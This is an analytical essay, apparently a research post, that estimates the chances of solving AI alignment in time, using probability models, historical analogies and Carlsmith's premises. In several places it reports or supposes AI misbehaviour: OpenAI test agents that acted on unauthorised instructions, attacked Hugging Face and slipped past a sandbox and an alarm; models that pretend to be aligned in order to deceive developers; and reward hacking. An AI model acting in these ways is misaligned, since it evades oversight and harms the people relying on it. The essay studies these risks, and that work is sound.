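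Moving the deadline by a couple of years changes the chance of success a great deal. If the automated coder were the deadline, and the mean time to a solution were still ten years, an exponential distribution for the deadline with Kokotajlo's median would give researchers about a 25% chance of success, compared with 38% using Lifland's median.

### Whether developers get more than one try

Missing a deadline is less serious if people can learn from the failure and try again. In *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that they cannot do this with alignment. He says developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible, and that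 people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Today's developers have no such textbook, and they have limited time and only one try.

Retries greatly increase the chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, at least one of twenty will work 88% of the time.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but he expects many of the problems of superintelligence not to appear in them. For example, a model that behaves well to deceive its developers must be capable enough to see the point of doing so. If that problem appears at a typical stage, about half of the problems will appear later. Researchers could try to provoke them early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the lethal ones and find remedies that still worked on a superintelligence.

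In a passage reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, compare this to testing a future dictator. Making a colleague the mock dictator of a town reveals little about how he would rule a country, because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away.

Leike expects today's models to develop into an automated alignment researcher through many small improvements, so that developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough, goes further. Transformer quotes him as saying "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, because models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. In *Alignment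 will happen by default. What's next?* he proposes that developers use each aligned model to help align its successor.

Yudkowsky's claim holds only if failure becomes irreversible at some level of capability, and some problems that matter at that level give too little warning beforehand. The reply holds only if failures appear while they are still small, and developers notice, understand and fix them before the next model arrives. For Garriga-Alonso's chain to work, every model in it must also be aligned, because a misaligned model could pass its flaws on to the successor it helps to train.

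Even if capability grows gradually, there is still a first system that could take over if it tried. An alignment researcher in the same discussion accepts that AI may eventually have such power but doubts that it would come without warning, because generation after generation of models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks people are more likely to have had "many shots and missed them all". This is a good objection to the idea that the outcome depends on a single surprise. Another participant replies that even a monitoring method improved after many failures gets its only real test when a takeover is possible. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions the book leaves open.

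The July attack supports both sides. It was a serious failure that people survived, and OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task is impossible. Garriga-Alonso had also argued that models too weak to take over are too weak to hide their plotting when they reason in writing, and OpenAI's agents did record much of their misconduct in their written reasoning. But nobody acted on that record in time. Staff fixed the fault they could see on 5 July and restarted the tests, and the same behaviour returned within days. In his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, Garriga-Alonso moves closer to Yudkowsky by conceding that, for future models, people have to forecast what AGI will look like and solve the issues before they come up.

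Iteration can also work but be too slow. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the agents' first message and the alert that led the company to discover the attack. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, they grow by about half in 68 days. Ajeya Cotra, one of the lead investigators of the attack, thought the attack was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* quotes her as saying she is "not sure that we will get another warning shot before it's too late".

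## Estimating the difficulty of a problem nobody has solved

The examples of a race between two dates assumed that researchers would need ten years on average to find a solution. For most safety problems, nobody can give such a figure with any confidence, or even say whether the problem needs a hundred researcher-years or a million, where a researcher-year is one person working full time for a year.

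In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate the chance of solving one-off problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling Goldbach's conjecture. Anyone can estimate how long it will take to proofread a 100,000-word book by timing a few pages and multiplying, but researchers have no comparable sample of a research problem. They may answer most of its sub-questions quickly and still be far from done, if one remaining sub-question accounts for almost all the difficulty.

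### Spreading belief over orders of magnitude

Cotton-Barratt supposes that each problem has a fixed but unknown difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it completely, and that researchers gain nothing until they reach it. As a rough test of whether someone doesn't know even the order of magnitude of D, he asks whether they give more than a 30% probability to any range from X to 10X. If they don't, they have little reason to think a difficulty between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years is much more likely than one between 10,000 and 100,000.

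The simplest way to express this is to give each tenfold range of D the same probability, which means spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of D. Spreading it evenly over D itself would be a much stronger claim, because with a ceiling of 10 million researcher-years, it would put 90% of the probability above one million.

Let a be the lowest plausible difficulty and b the ceiling. The chance that D is at most y is then the share of the logarithmic range that lies below y:

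P(D ≤ y) = ln(y/a) / ln(b/a).

Now suppose that researchers have spent effort x without success, and that they would have recognised a solution. They have learnt that D is greater than x. The conditional probability of success by y is the chance that D lies between x and y, divided by the chance that it lies above x:

P(D ≤ y | D > x) = [ln(y/x) / ln(b/a)] / [ln(b/x) / ln(b/a)] = ln(y/x) / ln(b/x).

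The lower limit a cancels, so nobody has to choose it. With a ceiling of 10 million researcher-years and 10,000 already spent, doubling the total effort gives a chance of solving the problem of ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10%. A tenfold increase gives ln 10 / ln 1,000, or 33%.

The figure of 10,000 person-years is plausible for AI safety as a whole. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a forum post from 2026, puts the effort so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. These numbers are very rough because they came from language models, whose estimates differed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) used a stricter count and found about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022, which is growth of about 40% a year.

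Suppose, generously, that all 1,100 researchers worked on one problem. If their number stayed the same for five years, they would add 5,500 researcher-years and have a 6% chance of solving it. If it kept growing by 40% a year, they would add about 17,000 and have a 14% chance. These chances also depend on past effort, which is uncertain. The same 5,500 researcher-years would give a 12% chance if the field had put in only 3,600 so far, but 3% if it had put in 27,000.

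### Logarithmic returns

As estimated today, each doubling of total effort adds ten percentage points to the chance of a solution. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but takes twice as much work. The gain from one more researcher-year is the derivative of the formula, 1 / (y ln(b/x)). The next researcher-year therefore adds about 1 in 69,000 to the chance of a solution, and one spent after the total has reached 100,000 adds about 1 in 690,000.

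If 100,000 researcher-years of work fail to solve the problem, the next doubling has a 15% chance of success (ln 2 / ln 100). This is a higher chance than a doubling had before, because the ceiling hasn't moved and less of the range remains. But the doubling now takes ten times as many researcher-years, so each one still adds a smaller chance of success than before.

In another essay, from 2015, Cotton-Barratt argues that logarithmic returns also apply to whole fields with many separate problems. If a field has about as many problems of difficulty 1,000 as of difficulty 100, and the harder ones are no more valuable, solving the harder group takes ten times the resources for the same benefit. The field then makes only steady progress even if its resources grow exponentially. Nicholas Rescher noticed this pattern in science in 1978. Similarly, the number of new drugs approved in the United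 States has risen roughly in a straight line while spending on research has grown exponentially.

This argument applies less well to AI safety if one discovery matters far more than the rest, because progress then comes in a jump. Cotton-Barratt excludes such cases, and he expects the pattern not to hold at the beginning and end of a field. Young fields may do better than logarithmic returns, which would be good news for AI safety. The funder Open Philanthropy uses logarithmic returns as its default for grants, but according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, it has modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell with a flatter curve. On that curve, doubling spending makes the next dollar 23% less valuable, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns.

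### The ceiling and its alternatives

The model doesn't determine the ceiling, so someone has to judge how much effort would certainly be enough, perhaps by looking at the largest research programmes in history. Errors in this judgement have a limited effect because the model uses the logarithm of the ceiling. If 10,000 researcher-years have been spent, doubling that effort has a 15% chance of success with a ceiling of one million researcher-years, and a 5% chance with a ceiling of 10 billion. Raising the ceiling ten-thousandfold therefore reduces the chance by two thirds.

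A more serious mistake would be to assume that the problem has a solution at all. Cotton-Barratt allows for this by asking how likely success is by the time effort reaches some high level, and a forecaster can answer 50% instead of 100%. Past failure should also affect this judgement. Suppose that people initially thought there was a 70% chance that a problem was solvable, with a difficulty anywhere from 10 to 10 million researcher-years. Spending 10,000 without success rules out half of that logarithmic range. The chance that the problem is solvable falls to

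0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3) ≈ 0.54,

and the chance that a doubling succeeds falls from 10% to 5.4%. The lower limit matters again in this calculation, because it determines how much of the range the failure has ruled out.

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, avoid a ceiling altogether by using a Pareto distribution. They applied it to the time until researchers would have a clear idea of how much work AGI still needs, which MIRI's *New Paper* compares to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway. Applied to effort, it gives

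P(D ≤ y | D > x) = 1 − (x/y)^α.

Under the Pareto distribution, every doubling has the same chance of success regardless of how many have already failed, and the shape parameter α determines that chance. If α = 0.15, a doubling succeeds about 10% of the time and a tenfold increase 29%, close to the earlier example. The first model has a ceiling at a thousandfold increase, so an increase that large is certain to succeed, but under the Pareto distribution it still fails about 35% of the time.

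α is hard to choose. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula for the chance of an event that has not happened yet, implies α = 1, which means a doubling would succeed half the time. Cotton-Barratt thinks people will find it easier to name a sensible ceiling. In a report on when AGI might arrive, Open Philanthropy instead chose several distributions by analogy with past cases, then gave more weight to those that fitted the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

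### When people know more about the problem

All these models are for people who know very little about a problem, and even a little knowledge of its structure can be reason to reject their estimates. When Covid-19 appeared, raising total spending on a vaccine from $1 million to $2 million could not have solved the problem, because distributing the doses alone would cost far more. Likewise, if every solution to a safety problem required at least 30,000 researcher-years of routine engineering, raising the total effort from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years could not solve it, whatever the formula gives.

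Cotton-Barratt also considers a problem with a slow but certain method that takes, say, 100,000 units of effort. The difficulty then cannot exceed 100,000, and a good part of the probability is at exactly 100,000, because people may not find a shortcut. Checking a neural network on every possible input is such a method, but it takes so much effort that the upper limit is too high to be useful.

Researchers can often see that a solution is not close. For example, nobody expects another $100 to produce a working fusion reactor today, though the formula gives it a tiny chance. The money may still bring the eventual solution slightly forward. But when there is a deadline, work that only produces a solution in twenty years does not help against a danger that arrives in five.

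### Effort and calendar time

The formulas estimate effort, which has to be converted into a date before it can be compared with a deadline. A field can make that conversion only if it can hire capable people and give them useful work to do in parallel. Suppose a solution needs 20,000 researcher-years, including ten two-year experiments that each depend on the result of the one before. It will take at least twenty years whether the field has 1,000 researchers or 10,000.

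A problem can stay open for decades without receiving much work. The P versus NP problem in computer science asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP in the 55 years since Stephen Cook posed it. More money would not have helped much, because few people are able to work on it productively. The Apollo programme, by contrast, could use enormous numbers of engineers.

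The post's author thinks AI might contribute millions of person-years of alignment research within a few years, if people could trust it. People would still have to plan the work, check it and independently repeat important results. That would limit the speed-up, especially for problems where checking is the hard part.

### Split belief

A forecaster might give a problem a 50% chance of being solved because they think the outcome is still open and more work could change it. They might also give 50% because they think the problem is either so easy that researchers will almost certainly solve it or so hard that they almost certainly won't, without knowing which. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a vote in a city council. Lobbying may work well if the members are undecided, but it will probably achieve little if they will all follow a mayor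 who has already made up his mind. An outsider who doesn't know the mayor's opinion would give even odds in both cases.

The paper makes this precise with its hidden-difficulty model. Let p be the objective chance of success, roughly the share of nearly identical worlds in which people succeed. The model assumes that each unit of effort raises the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by the same amount α (unrelated to the Pareto parameter). The gain in p from a small unit of effort is then αp(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and tiny near 0 or 1.

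If the forecaster is unsure about p and its mean is m, the expected gain is

α × E[p(1 − p)] = α × [m(1 − m) − Var(p)],

because the expected value of p² is m² plus the variance. A forecaster who is sure that p is 50% expects a gain of 0.25α. One who gives equal weight to 1% and 99% has the same mean but a variance of 0.2401, which leaves 0.0099α, about 25 times less. For instance, an effort that multiplied the odds by 2.72 would raise a 50% chance to 73%. It would raise 1% only to 2.7% and 99% to 99.6%, an average gain of just over one percentage point.

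Extra effort changes the outcome only if the problem's difficulty lies between the effort researchers would have put in anyway and the new total. A log-uniform belief about difficulty always puts some probability in that range, but a split belief may put almost none there.

Forethought applied the model to humanity's chance of a mostly great future, given that it survives. Uncertainty about this chance reduced the expected value of extra work by about 60%, which Fin, who wrote the analysis, found surprisingly small. He also had to choose rather contrived assumptions to get a probability distribution with large peaks near 0 and 1. The result depends on the assumption that effort changes the log-odds of success by the same amount in easy and hard worlds. That may be false for safety research, where a discovery might help only if the problem is of the kind it addresses.

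Some people seem to hold split beliefs about how hard alignment is. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a well-known diagram of opinions on a scale that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP, to impossible. According to *How hard a problem is alignment*, the curve for Anthropic's view peaks around the steam engine and Apollo, and again near impossible. Someone who believes this should be especially interested in research that reveals how hard the problem is, even if it does little to solve it. Evidence that alignment is as hard as Apollo would justify spending on that scale, and evidence that it is impossible would be a strong reason not to build superintelligence.

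### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

A forecaster can start from a reference class, such as mathematical conjectures, which usually have known dates for when they were posed and settled. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a 2020 study by Asya Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, used a list of conjectures from Wikipedia. It included unsolved conjectures by counting one that has been open for 80 years, for example, as a wait of at least 80 years. The waiting times fitted an exponential distribution with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in the next ten years.

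Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been settled, and could not reject an average wait of 100 years. They considered this figure quite uncertain. Several other distributions fitted about equally well, and the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in step with the world's population. More mathematicians meant more effort per year, which makes it hard to tell from the waiting times how difficult the conjectures were.

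These figures give a rough estimate of the Pareto parameter, α. If total effort grows at a steady rate, a Pareto distribution over effort becomes an exponential distribution over time, with a rate of α times the growth rate. With growth of 2% a year, Bergal's half-life implies an α of about 0.3 and a 19% chance of success from each doubling of effort. Hisano and Sornette's rate implies an α of 0.5 and a 29% chance. Both chances are higher than the 10% in the earlier example, but effort on a new conjecture probably grows faster than 2% a year at first, which would make these estimates too high.

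Hisano and Sornette also gave P versus NP a 41% chance of a solution by 2024. They write that they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but their rate of 1% a year, without any growth, already gives a 41% chance that a conjecture posed in 1971 would be solved within 53 years. By 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was only 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%. Their estimate is almost four times too high because it doesn't condition on past failure, which is an easy mistake to make.

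The larger difficulty is that the conjectures people remember are not a representative sample. Hisano and Sornette think their list leaves out many that mathematicians settled within a few years or decades, because conjectures often become famous after attempts to prove them fail. Leaving these out makes the typical wait look too long. Bergal points out that people may also forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make it look too short. Most safety problems are young, and nobody knows yet which of them will become famous for being hard.

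The past rate may not continue either, because AI systems now work on such problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased, had solved three more of Paul Erdős's problems by August.

### Large engineering programmes

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger places alignment on Olah's scale of difficulty. He writes that if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, the problem is no harder than building the steam engine. He thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo program, because there has been little evidence against that, but he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as solving P versus NP.

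*How hard a problem is alignment* tries to put numbers on this scale. It estimates that making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900, and that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. The author then compares the fields at equal effort. Steam-engine safety was close to done after 10,000 person-years, around 1880 to 1890. Rocketry reached that total around 1950, when American engineers were still working from captured German V-2s. Alignment seems to the author less finished than steam-engine safety was at that point but further along than rocketry was, perhaps 10–20% done.

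If so, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. Doubling today's effort would then have almost no chance of finishing it, and a tenfold increase would almost certainly be enough. In the log-uniform example, those chances were 10% and 33%. The estimate depends on far more knowledge than the model does, and probably nobody has that knowledge, because judging what share of a problem remains requires knowing how hard the remaining parts are. Hubinger thinks developers have so far met only the easy versions of the main problems, so the last 80% could well take much more than four times the work of the first 20%.

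The comparisons are also uneven. The steam-engine figure covers only safety work, while the Apollo figure covers all of rocketry, because the author found it hard to separate safety work from the rest. A commenter on the post also pointed out that a person-year in 1850 produced less than one does today. The author replied that the estimate of 10–20% rests mainly on progress in the past five years, which already reflects modern tools. This reply supports the estimate of progress more than it supports the comparison to the nineteenth century.

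Apollo is on the scale of difficulty because it succeeded. A forecaster who looks only at famous achievements will miss the programmes that ran out of money or never worked, and will overestimate how often large efforts succeed. Even Apollo's record would be too low a standard for superintelligence, since one of its seven attempts to land on the Moon failed and three of its 33 astronauts died. Problems that AI safety researchers foresaw years ago would be a closer reference class, though a much smaller one.

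A problem that requires only a moderate amount of work can still take too long to solve. Engineers developed the steam engine over two centuries, learning from repeated boiler explosions. Hubinger expects developers to succeed if alignment is only this hard. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this and predicts that people would probably still die unless governments and AI developers took the risk of extinction more seriously.

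## Combining estimates for several problems

Safe superintelligence probably depends on solving more than one problem, so a forecaster has to combine the estimates for each. The calculation depends on whether people need every solution or only one. For example, Leike's automated alignment researcher has to be both capable and trustworthy. But to prevent a model from attacking other computers, only one of several measures has to work, such as a sandbox, a monitor that halts suspicious runs, or training that makes the model refuse.

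### When all are necessary and when one is enough

Let five problems each have an 80% chance of a solution in time, and let people need all five. If success on one has no bearing on the others, the chance of solving them all is

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

In practice the problems share causes. Today's training methods may turn out to be easy or hard to steer, for example, and that would affect many safety problems at once. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to an easy world, in which each problem has a 95% chance of a solution, and a hard world, in which each has a 65% chance. The average for each problem is still 80%, but the joint chance is now

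0.5 × 0.95^5 + 0.5 × 0.65^5 ≈ 0.44.

It is higher because each success is evidence that the world is an easy one. Solving the first problem raises the probability of the easy world from 50% to 59%, and the chance of solving the second from 80% to 83%. Once researchers have solved four, the fifth has a 90% chance. Multiplying these rising figures gives the same answer:

0.800 × 0.828 × 0.854 × 0.877 × 0.896 ≈ 0.44.

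When every step is necessary, the chance that all of them succeed is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) and so on, whether or not the steps are independent.

For alternatives, the forecaster multiplies the chances of failure instead. Three safeguards that each work with 50% probability all fail with probability 0.5^3 if they are independent, so at least one works 87.5% of the time. Now let each work with 80% probability in the easy world and 20% in the hard one. The average is still 50%, but the chance that at least one works falls to

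0.5 × (1 − 0.2^3) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^3) = 0.74.

If the first safeguard fails, the world is probably a hard one, and the second has only a 32% chance of working.

Shared difficulty therefore makes solutions tend to succeed or fail together, which helps when people need all of them and hurts when one is enough. In the extreme case, five problems that are either all solved or all unsolved have an 80% chance of all being solved, and three safeguards that always fail together are no better than one. This is why a different kind of safeguard can add more than a stronger one of the same kind. With two of the safeguards above in place, a third of the same kind raises the chance that at least one works from 66% to 74%. A weaker one that works only 40% of the time, but equally often in both worlds, would instead raise it to 80%.

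The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal tests, where OpenAI took fewer precautions than with its products. The production safeguards were off, and neither the sandbox nor the alarm stopped the attack.

Both calculations apply to control, Hubinger's fallback if researchers do not solve the alignment problems. If control had a 50% chance of preventing disaster whenever researchers had not solved all five problems, it would raise the chance of a good result from 44% to 72%. If it worked 80% of the time in the easy world and 20% in the hard one, the total would be only 62%, because people would mostly need control in the hard world, where it is less likely to work.

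### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, combines estimates of this kind to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

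| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
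| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he noted that his total had risen above 10%. Small changes in the premises' probabilities can produce a rise like that. Raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, for instance from 40% to 46%, doubles the product. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

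Only premise 3 is about solving alignment. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any conditions. He was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that only had to behave well under the conditions of its actual use, since developers can also limit its abilities and monitor it. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that a system would need a fairly specific set of motives to pretend to be aligned.

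Premises 4 and 5 concern deployment and correction. He gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false because he expected plenty of warnings before a trillion-dollar failure and thought companies had strong reasons to avoid one. But he also saw many developers with different levels of caution and little prospect of international coordination. For premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from disempowering everyone.

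If premise 3 is true, premises 4 to 6 together give a 25% chance of catastrophe (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). So in 2021 Carlsmith thought people had about a 75% chance of avoiding this catastrophe even if alignment proved hard and companies wanted to build these systems. If he had been certain that alignment was hard, his total would have risen only from 5% to 13%. His 5% is therefore not an estimate of how likely researchers are to fail at alignment.

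The first two premises look much more likely in late 2026 than they did in 2021, since developers are already competing to build AI agents that plan. With both at 95% and the other figures unchanged, the total would be 9%.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 also share an assumption, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the argument from power-seeking needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, all three premises become less likely. But someone who assumes premise 3 when estimating premise 4 has already granted much of the thesis and shouldn't count the same doubt again.

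### The objection to long chains of steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6% (0.5^6). By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance would have been 25%, but it was 75% on prediction markets.

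Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his three-part diagnosis. Forecasters don't really imagine a world in which the earlier stages have succeeded, so their later probabilities are too low. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, people like to give middling probabilities, so anyone who wants a claim to look unlikely can list more stages.

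The easy and hard worlds show what may have gone wrong with Silver's estimate. Suppose he had thought it equally likely that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Trump's chance of passing any single stage, taken alone, would still have been 50%, but his chance of winning the nomination would have been 27%. After passing four stages, he would almost certainly have been a strong candidate, with an 81% chance of passing the last two.

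A more recent dispute is about AI itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered a contest held by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. The authors, one of whom worked at OpenAI, took this to require use on a large scale and listed ten necessary events:

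- Researchers invent the algorithms (60%).
- They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do (40%).
- Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person (16%).
- Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots (60%).
- They hugely expand the production of chips and power (46%).
- Nothing derails progress: not regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) or a severe depression (95%).

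The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their figures are conditional, so they assumed a world already heading for AGI. Companies in that world build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, which makes AGI more likely, but it becomes less likely because governments are more inclined to regulate and countries more inclined to fight. They also say their steps are general enough to cover every realistic route to AGI, although they assume it will run on conventional chips.

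In principle this is a complete answer, because a product of correct conditional probabilities is correct however many there are. But small errors in the same direction compound. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had doubled the true probability of failure at every step, the right answer would be 12%, thirty times their figure. And a forecaster who never gives a step more than 90% can't get above 35% with ten steps, even for an event that is nearly certain.

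It is also hard to know whether a forecaster has adjusted each probability enough for the success of earlier steps. If AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run, it probably needs less computing power than the paper expected. Companies would then need fewer new chips, so the fifth step should become easier. The paper says its estimates account for such links, but readers can judge only whether 46% for the fifth step seems high enough.

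Even if the 0.4% were right, it would not be a safe estimate of the deadline for alignment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that the cost of everyday work doesn't matter if the danger is a single exceptional act, such as designing a weapon that kills everyone. A system could do that even if robots were expensive and its own hourly price were high.

Kaufman defends the method. Yudkowsky had attacked his estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He accepted that it is hard to adjust later probabilities enough when imagining that earlier steps succeeded. He had also made a related mistake in his first version, which had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He still thinks that going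 through the steps makes people less likely to be too optimistic about plans. He writes that businesses routinely predict how many people will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and that this works pretty well. This is fair evidence for the arithmetic, but businesses can measure each rate on past customers, while there is no similar data on superintelligences.

### Soares's reply to Carlsmith

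Carlsmith knew of the objection and restated his argument with three premises: such systems become feasible (65%), building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive (35%), and the deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering people (20%). The product is again about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of about 77%. Both used three premises, so the number of steps can't explain the gap. Soares thinks alignment is harder and expects less time to solve it.

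The shorter version is not an independent check, though. Carlsmith admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he could hardly have forgotten his earlier answer. Soares still thinks that Carlsmith's figures mostly come from the multiple-stage fallacy. As a remedy, Soares proposes listing the steps necessary for survival as well as those necessary for catastrophe. If catastrophe needs six steps and survival needs three, someone who gives every step 50% will get a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from the first, but a 12.5% chance of survival from the second, which implies an 87.5% chance of catastrophe.

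Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival needs everything on Soares's list. For example, a research field that isn't very competent might still solve alignment if the problem turns out to be easy. He also thinks multiplying probabilities is right for claims that really do need many steps, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

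He suggests making whatever links the steps an explicit premise. For Trump, that premise could have been that Trump was an effective campaigner. For AI, he names rapid gains in capability, a generally incompetent civilisation, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. The last differs from the others because it links the steps through Yudkowsky's reliability. How hard alignment is and how well governments respond may have little to do with each other, but if Yudkowsky proved right about one, a forecaster would have reason to trust him more on the other. That link matters for subjective probabilities as much as a physical cause would.

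### Splitting up the good outcomes

The opposite mistake is to list many separate ways an outcome could happen and add up their probabilities. Yudkowsky warns about this in his prediction market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where he asks traders what the reason will be. He counts an outcome as "okay" if living people don't die or suffer some other awful fate, and the future achieves at least 20% of its potential value.

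In March 2026 the leading answer, at 17%, was that something simple just works, such as training a model on human writing and then rewarding it for being kind. Alignment being easier than Yudkowsky predicts was at 15%, AI systems successfully doing the alignment research was at 13%, and a long delay and tremendous effort that solves alignment first was at 5%. A joke answer, that reality is so impressed by an argument with many separate good outcomes that it makes them more likely, was at 3%.

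These prices are conditional on an okay outcome. They add up to about 100% whether that outcome has a 5% chance or a 95% chance, so a long list of hopeful answers is no evidence that any of them will happen. Yudkowsky points out that, as a fiction writer, he could invent fifteen stories about how things might go well, and that each would give readers another chance to overestimate its plausibility. The fifteen stories add up to 75% if a reader gives each one 5%, but only 15% if each gets 1%, and few people can tell a 1% story from a 5% one. Some of the stories also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some futures twice. For instance, early AI systems might make people better at coordinating, which might then help them delay more dangerous systems, and that future would count towards both answers.

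Yudkowsky didn't split the bad outcomes into separate scenarios. Someone could just as easily list fifteen ways for AI to kill everyone, give each 5%, and reach 75% for that too. A forecaster who makes both lists has assigned a total of 150% to two outcomes that can't both happen, so the total for at least one list must be too high.

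## How earlier anticipated problems have fared

Some safety problems are old enough that people can compare the original fears with what happened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) has the best-known list, which it illustrates with a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (side effects), or turn off its cameras so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). People might be too busy to check its work (scalable oversight). It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), or use harsh factory cleaning products in an office (distributional shift, meaning conditions unlike those in training).

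The group left out another common worry, whether AI could ever understand human values, and mentioned hostile inputs only briefly. By late 2026 these two problems and three from the list had turned out quite differently:

| Problem | Original fear | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding human values | Nobody could tell a machine what people value | Mostly solved, but replaced by the problem of making models act on what they understand |
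| Reward hacking | Agents would score well without doing the task | Open, though some models do it far less than others |
| Hostile inputs | Attackers could fool a model with specially made inputs | Reduced in the best models |
| Supervising work people cannot check | People could judge too little of an agent's work | Reduced where people can judge the work, open where they can't |
| Side effects | Agents would damage whatever their objective ignored | Original version mostly replaced; agents still do damage |

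### Understanding human values

According to Transformer, prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn human values. Many of the most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulations. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, but it could not have learned from those games why people mind being lied to. Nobody knew how to write human values into the reward by hand, either.

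Pretraining on human text removed most of this difficulty. Suppose a story reads "When Anna found out that her sister had read her diary, she was", and the next word is "furious". A model is trained to give that word a high probability, and it can do this more reliably if it has learned that people want privacy. Novels, court judgments and advice columns contain an enormous number of such cases. Developers only wanted models that predicted text well, but the models also gained a working knowledge of what people care about. Anthropic's constitution for Claude depends on that knowledge, because a model can't follow an instruction to be harmless without knowledge of what people count as harm.

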